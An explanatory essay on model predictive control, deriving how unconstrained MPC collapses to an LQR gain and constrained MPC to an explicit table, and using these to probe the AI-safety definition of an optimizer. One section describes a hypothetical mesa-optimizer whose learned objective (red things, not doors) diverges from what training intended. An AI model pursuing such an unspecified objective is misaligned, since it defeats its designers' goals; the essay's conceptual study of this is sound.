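# Optimized but not optimizing: LQR gains, explicit MPC tables and the definition of an optimizer

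## Two controllers that match an optimizer without running one

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer chooses each action by solving an optimization problem. The computer predicts how a physical system would respond to different sequences of actions, finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function, carries out the first action and then starts again. In *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, Bemporad ranks MPC among the most successful techniques in industry for controlling systems that have several inputs and outputs and must stay within limits.

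An engineer can sometimes do all of the optimizing before switching the controller on. The controller then needs only a single multiplication or a table of short formulas to compute each action. Both kinds of controller produce the same actions as one that optimizes while it runs, but without comparing alternatives. They are therefore useful test cases for the question of what makes a system an optimizer, which AI safety researchers have argued over for some years.

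### The parts of a control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that the controller acts on. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, and the input is the action that the controller applies to it. In a heated house, the house is the plant, the room temperature is the state and the heat from the furnace is the input.

In *Lecture 1*, Peet describes a thermostat that opens the gas valve when the measured temperature is below the desired one. The error is the desired temperature minus the measured one, and the thermostat's purpose is to drive it to zero. The thermostat's action depends on a measurement, which in turn depends on what the thermostat did earlier. This loop is feedback. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* adds the heat that leaks out of the house, which is a disturbance, an influence on the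 plant that the controller does not command. If a door is open, the thermostat needs no separate signal about it, because the room cools and the valve opens. A thermostat this simple does not forecast the temperature or compare alternatives.

MPC needs two further ideas, a cost and a horizon, and a plant simpler than a house is enough to show both. Take an idealized room that keeps its temperature unless a machine heats or cools it. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm (negative if it is too cold) and u the number of degrees that the machine adds during one time step. The next state, written x⁺, is then

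x⁺ = x + u.

The cost is a number that states how bad a given moment is. Here it is x² + u² per step. The first term penalizes distance from the desired temperature and the second penalizes the use of the machine. With only the first term the best policy would be to remove the whole error at once, and with only the second it would be to do nothing, so the sum forces a compromise. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which the controller adds up the cost. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, use this same plant as a textbook example, with a horizon of two steps and a charge of x² for the state in which the forecast ends. (They halve every term, which has no effect on which plan is cheapest.)

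Suppose that the room is one degree too warm. Some possible two-step plans compare as follows.

| First input, second input | Forecast of the state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 |
| −0.6, −0.2 | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.6 |

The last plan is the best of all possible plans, including the infinitely many not in the table. It cools the room by a little over half a degree, then by a fifth of a degree, and leaves a small error because the effort of removing it would outweigh the benefit.

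### The MPC loop

MPC solves a problem of this kind at every time step. The loop runs like this:

1. Measure the current state of the plant.
2. Find the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost over the horizon, starting from that state.
3. Apply the first input of the sequence and discard the others.
4. Once the plant has reached its next state, go back to the first step.

The solver is the program that carries out the second step. When the room is one degree too warm, it returns the inputs −0.6 and −0.2. The controller applies −0.6, which leaves the room 0.4 degrees too warm. The solver then starts again from there and returns −0.24 and −0.08. The second input applied is therefore −0.24, although the first plan had −0.2. The inputs differ even though nothing went wrong, because the horizon has moved forward one step and the new calculation includes a later state that the first one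 left out.

Solving the problem again at each step also gives the controller feedback. If warm air comes in through a door during the first step, leaving the room 0.7 degrees too warm instead of the forecast 0.4, the old plan still contains −0.2, but a new calculation gives −0.42. In *Autonomous Robotics*, Gupta and Srinivasa (2026) give two reasons for replanning. A plan executed blindly cannot respond to unexpected events, and if the model behind the forecast is wrong, its errors accumulate. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Model Predictive Control (MPC)* that the solver can reuse the previous solution at the next step instead of starting from scratch.

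MPC is appealing largely because it can handle the limits of real machines. Rawlings and colleagues restrict the input in their example to between −1 and 1, so the machine can change the temperature by at most one degree per step. If the room starts ten degrees too warm, the solver returns −1 and −1, and the forecast is 10, 9, 8. Minimizing a quadratic cost (one built from squares and products of the variables) under linear limits like these is called a quadratic program. The controller has to solve a new one at each time step, in time to act on the result, which Bemporad calls the main drawback of the method.

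### Two ways to remove the solver

For the room without limits, the first input that the solver returns is −0.6 times the state at every state. It returned −0.6 at a state of 1, −0.24 at 0.4 and −0.42 at 0.7. An engineer can therefore replace the solver with the rule u = −0.6x.

This works for every plant whose next state is a linear function of its present state and input, provided that the cost is quadratic and no limits apply. The rule is then u = −Kx, where the gain K is a fixed number, or a fixed matrix if the state consists of several numbers. Rawlings and colleagues show that, with a suitable penalty on the final state, MPC uses the same gain at any horizon. This is the gain of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is the optimal controller under these conditions.

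Once the input has limits, a single multiplication is not enough, since at ten degrees too warm it would call for an input of −6, which is outside them. The controller can still work without a solver at runtime, that is, while it is acting on the plant. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed that MPC with linear limits amounts to a continuous rule made of linear pieces, all of which an engineer can compute in advance. Explicit MPC stores these pieces in a table. Each row holds a region of states and an affine rule for it, which multiplies the state by a fixed gain and adds a constant. The table for the room needs three rows: full cooling when x is above 5/3 (more than 5/3 of a degree too warm), full heating when x is below −5/3, and multiplication of x by −0.6 in between. Because all the optimizing was done at design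 time, the controller only has to find the row that contains the current state and do the arithmetic.

Apart from rounding, the gain gives the same input as the solver at every state if there are no limits, and the table does so at every state it covers. The properties that engineers prove about MPC, such as the plant's stability, also hold for these replacements, as Bemporad points out for the table. Someone with a complete record of temperatures and inputs could not tell which controller was in use unless the record also included computation times.

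Such replacements are not always possible. According to Rawlings and colleagues, computing the rule for all states at once is usually intractable when the problem has limits or nonlinearities and the state has many dimensions, and MPC is useful because it needs the answer only for the plant's current state. They still consider the choice between computing online and computing beforehand "not an essential difference". The solver evaluates, one state at a time, a rule that could in principle be written down in full.

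### What counts as an optimizer

The difference is essential to one influential definition in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or the like for "elements that score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented" inside it. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so its input-output behavior does not settle the question. The paper's example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, since the searching was done by the person who designed it.

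The definition's examples of optimizers include planning algorithms, and the MPC solver fits the description well. Its search space is the set of possible input sequences, and its objective function is the cost that the programmer wrote into it. The multiplication u = −0.6x contains no list of alternatives and no formula for scoring them. The table seems to be a larger case of the same kind, since its rows hold instructions for computing inputs and no costs. Read literally, the definition makes the solver an optimizer and its two replacements things that somebody else has optimized.

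The definition was meant for machine learning, where programmers set up a training process instead of writing the finished program themselves. This process, typically gradient descent, adjusts the parameters of a neural network in small steps to improve its score on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the process the base optimizer, "an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective". It usually finds a network that is good at its task and does no optimizing itself. It might also find a network that runs a search internally, for example one that forecasts the results of several plans and picks among them. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they give as the opposite of *meta*) and define it as "a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer".

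The distinction matters to Hubinger and colleagues because a mesa-optimizer has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which no programmer specified. They imagine a network trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, a network that searches for routes to red things scores as well as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A network that does no searching has no mesa-objective in this sense. It can still have what they call a behavioral objective, the goal its behavior appears to serve, but they grant that even a brick arguably has one.

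Controllers offer a small, fully understood version of this arrangement. Calculating a gain or a table at design time roughly corresponds to training, and the finished controller corresponds to the trained network. The parallel is loose, since an engineer derives a gain from a written cost, while nobody has such a derivation for the parameters of a large network. This difference is useful because it is hard to find out what algorithm a network runs, so a dispute over whether it optimizes can easily turn into a dispute over the facts. With the room, every line of all three controllers is open to inspection, so any remaining disagreement must be about the word "optimizer" or the reasons for caring about it.

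Hubinger and colleagues note that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which leaves room for such disagreement. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called the paper's definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned other approaches, including an essay by Alex Flint and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behavior.

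The solver, the gain and the table all act alike, and the room ends up at the same temperature with any of them. Is only the solver an optimizer, and does the answer matter? Hubinger and colleagues look at the computation inside the controller that produces each input. Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, looks at what happens to the plant, and counts controller and plant together as an optimizing system if they tend toward a predictable target configuration.

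## How MPC without limits becomes one fixed gain

For the room without limits, the solver's first input was −0.6 times the state, whatever state the room started in. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, explains why. It solves a problem with many steps by starting at the last step and working backward. It normally has to store a separate answer for every state, so programmers mostly use it when there are finitely many states and actions. Gupta and Srinivasa point out that the method also works for continuous states and actions in the special case of a linear plant with a quadratic cost. One short formula then gives the answer for every state.

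### Working backward from the last step

Take any plant with one state and one input,

x⁺ = ax + bu,

and a cost of qx² + ru² per step. The numbers a and b make up the model: a determines how the state develops if nobody acts, and b determines how strongly the input changes it. The weights q and r set the price of error and the price of effort. In the room all four numbers are 1. The forecast ends with a charge of Px² for the final state, and this last P is the terminal weight.

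The cost-to-go of a state is the lowest total cost from that state to the end of the horizon. At the end there is nothing left to choose, so the cost-to-go is simply Px². One step earlier, the best input is the u that minimizes

qx² + ru² + P(ax + bu)².

The first two terms are the cost of the present step, and the third is the cost-to-go of the state that follows. For a given x, the sum is a parabola in u that opens upward. It has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

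2ru + 2bP(ax + bu) = 0.

Solving for u gives

u = −Kx, where K = abP / (r + b²P).

The best input is therefore a fixed multiple of the state. With this input the total cost comes to

(q + a²P − a²b²P² / (r + b²P)) x²,

which is again a number times x². The cost-to-go thus has the same form one step before the end as it had at the end, and only the number in front of x² has changed. The same calculation then works for the step before that, and so on back to the present. (A limit on the input would spoil this, because the lowest point of the parabola might lie out of reach.) The rule for updating the number,

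new P = q + a²P − a²b²P² / (r + b²P),

is the Riccati recursion. It does not contain x, so an engineer can run it at design time without knowing what states the plant will reach.

The recursion produces one gain for each step of the plan, but MPC applies only the first. At the next time step, the recursion starts from the same terminal weight and runs for the same number of steps, so it produces the same first gain. The input is therefore always the same gain times the current state.

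### The gains for the room

When a, b, q and r all equal 1, the formulas simplify to K = P / (1 + P) and new P = 1 + P / (1 + P). Starting from a terminal weight of 1, they give the following gains.

| Horizon | P for the state after the first step | Gain K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 steps | 1.6 | 0.615 |
| 4 steps | 1.615 | 0.618 |
| No end | 1.618 | 0.618 |

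The row for two steps contains the gain of 0.6 seen in the solver's answers. The row above it gives a gain of 0.5 with one step left, so at the forecast state of 0.4 the input is −0.2, which is the second input in the solver's plan.

McCausland's *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* solves the problem for exactly this plant and cost. The gains are 1/2, 3/5, 8/13, 21/34 and so on, which are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, …, where each number is the sum of the two before it). McCausland also solved a version in which the plan must end at a state of exactly zero, which amounts to an infinite terminal weight. Its gains are 1, 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21, and they approach the same limit from above. With a horizon of four steps, the choice of terminal weight hardly matters, because every weight from 1 upward gives a gain between 0.617 and 0.620.

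At the limit, the new P equals the old one, so P = 1 + P / (1 + P). This simplifies to P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The corresponding gain is 0.618. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) uses these sequences to extend the pattern to other plants with one state. It also derives an explicit formula that gives P at any step without running the recursion.

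Engineers call a plant together with its controller the closed loop. With the limiting gain, the closed loop of the room is

x⁺ = x − 0.618x = 0.382x.

A room that starts one degree too warm is 0.38 degrees too warm after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.06 after three.

### Plants with several states

Most plants need more than one number to describe them. The state x and the input u are then lists of numbers, matrices A and B replace a and b, and matrices Q and R replace q and r. The cost per step becomes xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where ᵀ marks a transposed vector or matrix, and the cost-to-go becomes xᵀPx. The derivation runs as before and gives

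K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

new P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

If P no longer changes from one step to the next, it solves the algebraic Riccati equation, which is the second formula with the same P on both sides. The gain computed from this P is the LQR gain. In *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator*, Lall obtains the same formulas, with the opposite sign for K because he writes the rule as u = Kx. He then applies them to receding-horizon control (another name for MPC) and finds that the controller is "a constant state feedback" for any horizon.

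The theory dates from 1960, when Rudolf Kalman published what Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, call the "definitive article", which he had presented at a conference the year before. Kalman traced the problem to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943. Earlier solutions described signals by their frequencies and were hard to turn into efficient algorithms, especially for plants with several inputs and outputs. Kalman described the plant by its state instead. He treated time as continuous, so in his paper the Riccati recursion is a differential equation that runs backward from the final time. He proved that it has a solution over any finite horizon and that the optimal input is a gain times the state. C. W. Merriam had already published the equation in 1959 for plants with one input, though in a form that Bernhard and Deschamps call difficult to recognize. Within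 a few years the engineers of the Apollo moon landings were using Kalman's theory extensively.

### When the fixed gain is the LQR gain

Without limits, MPC multiplies the state by a fixed gain if the model is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the model, weights and horizon stay the same from one time step to the next. This holds for any horizon and any terminal weight. Further conditions are needed for this gain to equal the LQR gain, which minimizes the cost over an infinite future.

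First, an optimal controller for the infinite future has to exist. Lall gives the example x⁺ = 2x + 0u, where the input has no effect, so the state doubles at every step and the total cost is infinite whatever the controller does. He excludes such cases by assuming that the plant is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to zero. The cost must also reflect the state's behavior. In another of Lall's examples, the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, and the cost gives effort a weight of 1 and error a weight of 0. Doing nothing then minimizes the cost, while the state doubles forever. Lall rules this out by also assuming observability, which for a plant with one state means that q is not zero.

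This condition is also needed to ensure that the algebraic Riccati equation has only one non-negative solution. Lall says that there is only one, but P = 0 and P = 3 both solve the equation in his own example. P = 0 gives the gain of zero that lets the state double, and P = 3 gives a gain of 1.5, which halves the state at every step. If q is positive and the plant is controllable, a plant with one state has exactly one positive solution.

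Given these conditions, MPC has the LQR gain at every horizon if its terminal weight solves the Riccati equation. The recursion then returns the weight unchanged, so it makes no difference how often it runs. Even a horizon of one step is enough, because the charge for the final state equals the cost of everything that will happen after it. MathWorks, the company behind the engineering software MATLAB, gives its users this recipe for making the two costs equivalent: compute the Riccati matrix with the LQR command and enter it as the terminal weight. The recipe also requires the solver to be free to change the input at every step of the forecast. (Some MPC programs let it vary only the first few inputs, to save time.)

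For a plant with one state and nonzero a and b, no other terminal weight works, because different values of P always give different gains and the recursion never maps two different values to the same one. With several states there are exceptions, because the gain may depend on only some of the entries of P.

Other terminal weights still give a good approximation if the horizon is long. Near the limit, each additional step multiplies the remaining error in P by the square of the closed-loop factor. For the room this is 0.382², or about 0.15, so each step removes about 85 percent of the error. Veldman and Zuazua (2022), in *Local Stability and Convergence of Unconstrained Model Predictive Control*, derive explicit error estimates that depend on the length of the forecast, and find exponential convergence to the infinite-horizon solution when the controller has an exact linear model. Real models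 are not exact, and Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2026), in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, study how the controller's performance depends on the tradeoff between the horizon and errors in the model and terminal cost.

### A horizon that is too short

In the room, the difference between a horizon of one step and an infinite one is only that between a gain of 0.5 and a gain of 0.618. Both bring the temperature back to where it should be. With other plants, the difference decides whether the controller works at all. Consider

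x⁺ = 2x + u, with q = 1 and r = 10.

This plant moves away from its target when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand, and the objective weights effort ten times as heavily as error. With a terminal weight of 1 and a horizon of one step, the gain is K = 2 / (10 + 1), or about 0.18. The closed loop is x⁺ = 1.82x, so an error of 1 grows to almost 400 within ten steps.

For LQR, the Riccati equation reduces to P² − 31P − 10 = 0. Its positive solution is about 31.3, the gain is 1.52 and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.48x. After ten steps, an error of 1 shrinks to less than 0.001.

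The solver makes no mistake in the first case. Starting from a state of 1, an input of −0.18 costs 4.64 over the one-step forecast, which is the lowest cost possible. Doing nothing costs 5, and the LQR input of −1.52 costs about 24. The larger input is worth its price because it prevents the error from doubling again and again, but nearly all of that benefit falls after the end of the forecast. Longer forecasts include more of it:

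| Horizon | Gain K | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.18 | x⁺ = 1.82x |
| 2 steps | 0.63 | x⁺ = 1.37x |
| 3 steps | 1.16 | x⁺ = 0.84x |
| 4 steps | 1.41 | x⁺ = 0.59x |
| No end (LQR) | 1.52 | x⁺ = 0.48x |

The state diverges with a horizon of one or two steps and converges with three or more. With a one-step horizon, raising the terminal weight above 10 also makes the state converge, and a weight of 31.3 gives exactly the LQR gain.

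Kalman warned in 1960 that engineers often wrongly assumed an optimal controller was stable. *Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control* (Nevistić and Primbs, 1997) gives conditions, which apply to any terminal weight, under which finite-horizon MPC stabilizes the plant and stays within a chosen distance of the best infinite-horizon performance. An engineer can check these conditions before switching the controller on, using only the results of the Riccati recursion.

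A fixed gain of 0.18 reproduces the short-sighted solver perfectly, including its divergence. A gain that matches a solver can therefore still fail to bring the plant to its target, and so can a controller that searches at every step.

### What is left at runtime

Once the engineer has computed K, the controller needs very little. The two versions for a plant with one state compare as follows.

| | MPC with a solver | Fixed gain |
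|---|---|---|
| Stored | a, b, q, r, the terminal weight, the horizon and the solver program | K |
| Computed at each step | The input sequence with the lowest forecast cost | K times x, with the sign reversed |

With several states and inputs, K is a matrix with one row per input and one column per state. For ten states and three inputs it holds 30 numbers, and each time step takes 30 multiplications and some additions.

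The model, the weights and the horizon all influenced the value of K, but the finished controller doesn't store any of them separately. (This leaves open how much of them someone could work out from K.) The finished controller doesn't compare inputs either. Even at design time, the comparison consisted of setting a derivative to zero, which finds the best input without listing the others.

If the sensors cannot measure the whole state, the controller has to estimate it. The standard way to do this is with the Kalman filter, from another of Kalman's 1960 papers. As Bernhard and Deschamps describe it, the filter predicts the next state from a model of the plant and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The controller then multiplies the estimate by a gain that the engineer computed in advance. This controller does use a model to forecast one step ahead while it runs, but it still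 has no cost function and no alternatives to choose from.

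## How MPC with limits becomes a table of affine rules

The derivation of the fixed gain no longer works once the input has limits. The best plan is still easy to calculate if its active constraints, the limits it touches, are known. For each set of active constraints, one affine rule gives the plan from the state, and that rule is optimal over a whole region of states. Working out every region and its rule in advance gives a complete table.

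Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) give an algorithm for this conversion in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, two years after the first paper on the method. The general method, called multiparametric quadratic programming, solves a quadratic program for all values of several parameters at once. In MPC the parameters are the numbers that make up the state.

### The state as a parameter

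We return to the room example, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a horizon of two steps. We change the terminal weight from 1 to 1.618 so that, without limits, MPC would have the LQR gain of 0.618 at every horizon.

Call the two inputs of the plan u₀ and u₁. The forecast states are x, x + u₀ and x + u₀ + u₁, and the total cost is

x² + u₀² + (x + u₀)² + u₁² + 1.618(x + u₀ + u₁)².

The later states no longer appear. The unknowns are u₀ and u₁, while x is a parameter, a number that affects the answer but is fixed when the solver runs. The limits are four linear inequalities: u₀ ≤ 1, −u₀ ≤ 1, u₁ ≤ 1 and −u₁ ≤ 1.

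The same substitution works for any linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear limits. If u stands for the whole sequence of inputs, the problem is to minimize

½uᵀHu + xᵀFu, subject to Gu ≤ w + Ex.

The matrices H, F, G and E and the vector w depend on the model, the weights, the limits and the horizon, but not on the state x. The term Ex comes from limits on the state. For example, if the room must be at most five degrees too warm after the first step, the limit x + u₀ ≤ 5 becomes u₀ ≤ 5 − x.

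### From active constraints to a region

Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, give a short modern derivation of the table. It attaches to each limit a multiplier, which measures how fast the cost would fall if the limit were a little looser. A plan is optimal if it meets four conditions:

1. The plan respects every limit.
2. No multiplier is negative.
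3. The multiplier of every limit that the plan does not touch is zero.
4. For each input, the derivative of the cost and the multipliers of the limits on that input balance out. If the input touches no limit, the derivative is zero.

(The last condition is worded here for limits on single inputs, as in the room.)

Suppose that the first input is at its lower limit and the second is at neither of its limits. Then u₀ = −1, and the derivative of the cost with respect to u₁ must be zero:

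2u₁ + 3.236(x + u₀ + u₁) = 0.

With u₀ = −1 this gives u₁ = 0.618 − 0.618x. The answer is affine in x because the equations are linear and x occurs in them only as an added term. The same happens in larger problems, because fixing the active constraints leaves a set of linear equations.

Next the engineer finds the states for which this guess about the active constraints is right. The second input must not fall below −1, which requires x ≤ 2.618. The multiplier of the lower limit on the first input, 3.236x − 5.236, must not be negative, which requires x ≥ 1.618. The remaining inequality, u₁ ≤ 1, holds for all these states. The guess is therefore right for x between 1.618 and 2.618, and this interval is the region. All the conditions are linear inequalities in the state, so a region always has flat faces. For a plant with two states, it is a polygon.

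Some guesses are wrong for every state. If the first input were at −1 and the second at +1, one multiplier would require x ≥ 0.764 and the other x ≤ −0.618. No state satisfies both, so full cooling followed by full heating is never the best plan, and the engineer discards this set.

Each of the two inputs can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which makes nine conceivable sets. Four of them turn out to be impossible. The other five cover all states:

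| State x | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.618 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.618 to −1.618 | 1 | −0.618 − 0.618x |
| −1.618 to 1.618 | −0.618x | −0.236x |
| 1.618 to 2.618 | −1 | 0.618 − 0.618x |
| Above 2.618 | −1 | −1 |

Neighboring rows give the same inputs at their shared border. At x = 1.618, for instance, both rows give a first input of −1 and a second input of −0.382.

MPC applies only the first input, and that column contains just three different rules, so the engineer can merge the first two rows and the last two. The resulting control law is −0.618x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1.

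With a longer horizon, the best plan cools at full power until the room is at most 1.618 degrees too warm and then follows the gain. Each extra degree at the start requires another step of full cooling, so the borders lie at 1.618, 2.618, 3.618 and so on, with matching borders on the cold side. A horizon of N steps has 2N borders and 2N + 1 regions. There are 3ᴺ conceivable sets, so at a horizon of ten steps only 21 of 59,049 occur. The rule for the first input is the same clipped gain at every horizon.

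### The general result

For a discrete-time linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the best input is a continuous, piecewise-affine function of the state. Bemporad and colleagues show this for both MPC and the constrained infinite-horizon problem. The cost needs a positive weight on every input, as in the room, so that each state has at most one best plan. Schaller and colleagues derive the table's continuity from this uniqueness and note that continuity gives some protection against numerical errors. A rounding error near a border may select the wrong row, but the two rows give almost the same input there.

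The table covers only states for which some plan meets all the limits. In the room example, this includes every state, because only the inputs have limits. If the temperature also has limits, some states may have no such plan, and then neither the solver nor the table can supply an input.

The flat borders depend on discrete time. In continuous time a limit can become active at any instant, and some of the borders are curved. Until recently, engineers could only approximate these regions, using a trained classifier. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) compute the borders exactly in *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems*. Once they fix the order in which limits become active and the times at which this happens, every condition on a border is a linear equation in the initial state. Their example, an industrial evaporator, has seven regions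 with four flat borders and four curved ones.

### When clipping the gain is not enough

For many plants with two states, applying the LQR gain and clipping the result is not enough to handle limits, though the room example might suggest it is. A common example is the double integrator, in which the input changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position, like a cart on a frictionless rail. MathWorks' *Explicit MPC Control of a Single-Input-Single-Output Plant* applies explicit MPC to a double integrator with a limited input, using a ten-step forecast.

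A smaller version is short enough to solve by hand. Let p be the cart's position relative to the target and v its velocity, with

p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = v + u,

inputs between −1 and 1, a cost of p² + v² + u² per step, a horizon of two steps and a charge of p² + v² for the final state. Without limits, the first input would be −0.286p − v. With limits, the formula depends on the position:

| Position | First input, before clipping to ±1 |
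|---|---|
| Below −7 | 0.25 − 0.25p − v |
| −7 to 7 | −0.286p − v |
| Above 7 | −0.25 − 0.25p − v |

The full plan has nine regions, so every possible set of active constraints occurs here. The first input follows five rules: the three in the table, full power forward and full power backward.

Suppose the cart is 20 units short of the target and approaching it at a velocity of 5.5. The clipped gain gives an input of 0.21, which speeds the cart up, but the correct table gives −0.25, which slows it down. The gain was calculated as if the cart could brake by 2.86 at the next step. The limit is 1, so the best plan starts braking now. The table's first row therefore reflects a limit that the input reaches only at the next step.

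### Finding all the regions at design time

The most direct method is to try every set of active constraints, solve its equations and keep it if its region is not empty. Schaller and colleagues point out that an engineer can also use this method to solve for a single state, by trying sets until one satisfies all the conditions. Computing a table therefore means trying the alternatives at design time, for all states together. Deriving the fixed gain did not involve trying alternatives.

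Trying every set soon becomes impractical. *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Jones and Kvasnica from the Swiss university EPFL, gives the example of a plant with two states and two inputs, a horizon of five steps and limits on every state and input, which has 1,048,576 candidate sets. Jones and Kvasnica recommend moving from region to region instead. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses each of its faces. At a face, one of the region's conditions is about to fail, which shows how the set of active constraints has to change on the other side. Usually one constraint becomes active or inactive, and sometimes two change at once. The work then grows with the number of regions rather than the number of candidate sets.

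According to Jones and Kvasnica, 99 percent of the computation goes into deciding which inequalities are real faces of a region and which are redundant, which takes one linear program per inequality. The method also relies on the regions forming a connected whole without overlaps. Jones and Kvasnica show that this holds for convex quadratic programs except in degenerate cases, where several sets of active constraints fit the same states. Shifting the problem very slightly removes the degeneracy. For linear programs, *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) mentions a later finding that this kind of exploration is not guaranteed to discover every region. If the algorithm missed a region, the controller would have no rule for the states in it.

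Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, arrange the search as a tree that starts with no active constraints and adds one at a time. They first rewrite the problem with new variables, each between −1 and 1, linked by linear equations. Each new candidate then comes from taking a variable strictly between these limits and fixing it at one of them. Because a candidate differs from its parent by one constraint, the algorithm can update the parent's inverted matrix by inverting only a two-by-two matrix, instead of inverting a new one. A quick test discards many candidates before the slower test for an empty region. These steps reduce the time spent on each region but not the number of regions, and Mihai and colleagues say the enumeration still grows exponentially with the number of states and the horizon.

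### Finding the right region at runtime

The controller finds the right row of the table for the room by comparing the temperature with 1.618 and −1.618. With several state variables, a linear inequality defines each face of a region. To check it, the controller multiplies each variable by a stored coefficient, adds the results and compares the sum with another stored number.

Jones and Kvasnica describe two ways to organize these comparisons. In a sequential search, the controller goes through the regions one after another until it finds one whose inequalities all hold. This works for every table, but the time grows in proportion to the number of regions. In a search tree, the engineer chooses a plane that leaves about half of the regions on each side, divides each half in the same way and continues until single regions remain. The controller then only has to determine on which side of each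 plane the state lies. Under ideal conditions ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand regions. In practice a plane may cut through some regions, which then appear on both sides and make the tree larger. Building the tree also takes considerable time, and Jones and Kvasnica consider it reasonable for fewer than 1,000 regions. (Some tables allow a third method, which computes one value per region and picks the region by comparing the values.)

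Schaller and colleagues list further practical advantages of a table. A general solver improves its answer step by step, so an engineer has to check that it will converge in time. A table lookup doesn't have to converge, and its longest possible computation time is known before the controller is switched on. It also involves no division, so the program can't fail by dividing by zero. The table's numbers can often be stored at lower precision, which suits cheap hardware.

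### Speed and storage

Jones and Kvasnica illustrate the speedup with a multicore processor. The controller sets the cores' clock frequencies so that they complete the requested work without overheating. The resulting rule assigns all the work at once when the chip is cold and shifts work to the cooler cores when it is warm.

Computing this controller took 196 seconds at design time. The table consists of 17,969 numbers, or 71 kilobytes. Each control action takes 10,737 arithmetic operations, compared with about 4.12 million for the commercial solver CPLEX. On a processor that performs 70 billion operations per second, they would take about 0.15 microseconds instead of 59. These times come from the operation counts, so they leave out delays such as fetching the table from memory. The temperature depends on the square of the frequency, so the plant is not linear, and the table is based on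 a piecewise-affine approximation of it.

Schaller and colleagues measured running times for a problem that fits the theory exactly, with a linear plant of six states, one limited input and a horizon of five steps. Their software produced a table of 63 regions in about nine seconds. On a laptop, the table returned an input in 0.001 milliseconds on average, while a solver they generated specifically for the same problem took 0.790 milliseconds. The compiled programs were similar in size, at 93 kilobytes for the table and 110 for the solver.

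This case favors the table, because the solver's program hardly grows when the problem does. In another of their examples, which distributes money among seven stocks, the table has 127 regions and takes 234 kilobytes, while the generated solver takes 76 kilobytes. The table was still faster by a factor of 14.

### Why tables become too large

The room's table grows by only two regions per additional step, even before merging, because the room has one state, its temperature. As the starting temperature rises, the set of active constraints changes in a fixed order, and most of the possible sets never occur. The double integrator has two states, position and velocity, that can vary independently, and all nine possible sets occur. Additional states allow more combinations of active constraints, and each additional step or input adds limits that can be active or inactive.

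The number of conceivable sets is only an upper bound on the number of regions, and problems differ widely in how close they come to it. Schaller and colleagues found 5 regions out of a possible 128 in a problem about household electricity, but 127 out of 128 in the one about stocks. Even small changes to the objective can affect the number. Jones and Kvasnica varied only the weight on effort in a problem with two states and one input, and the table had 11 regions at one setting, 39 at another and 315 at a third. They say nothing is known about how a problem's parameters determine the number of regions, so an engineer may have to compute the table to find out whether it fits in memory.

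As a rule of thumb, Jones and Kvasnica recommend explicit MPC for plants with three to six states and tables of up to about 1,000 regions. A solver handles one state at a time and stores the matrices of the quadratic program once, while the table stores a separate rule and set of borders for each region. *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program* (2026) gives the table's exponential growth as a reason for training a neural network to replace it.

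### What approximations give up

An engineer can shrink a table that is too large by accepting inputs slightly worse than the optimum. The controller then no longer matches the solver exactly, so properties such as stability need a new proof.

In Jones and Kvasnica's method, the engineer decides in advance how many regions the hardware can store. The algorithm starts with a coarse approximation of the optimal cost, then repeatedly adds a region where the approximation is worst until it reaches that number. The controller then interpolates between inputs that are optimal at certain points. Its inputs always respect the limits, because any average of permissible plans is also permissible.

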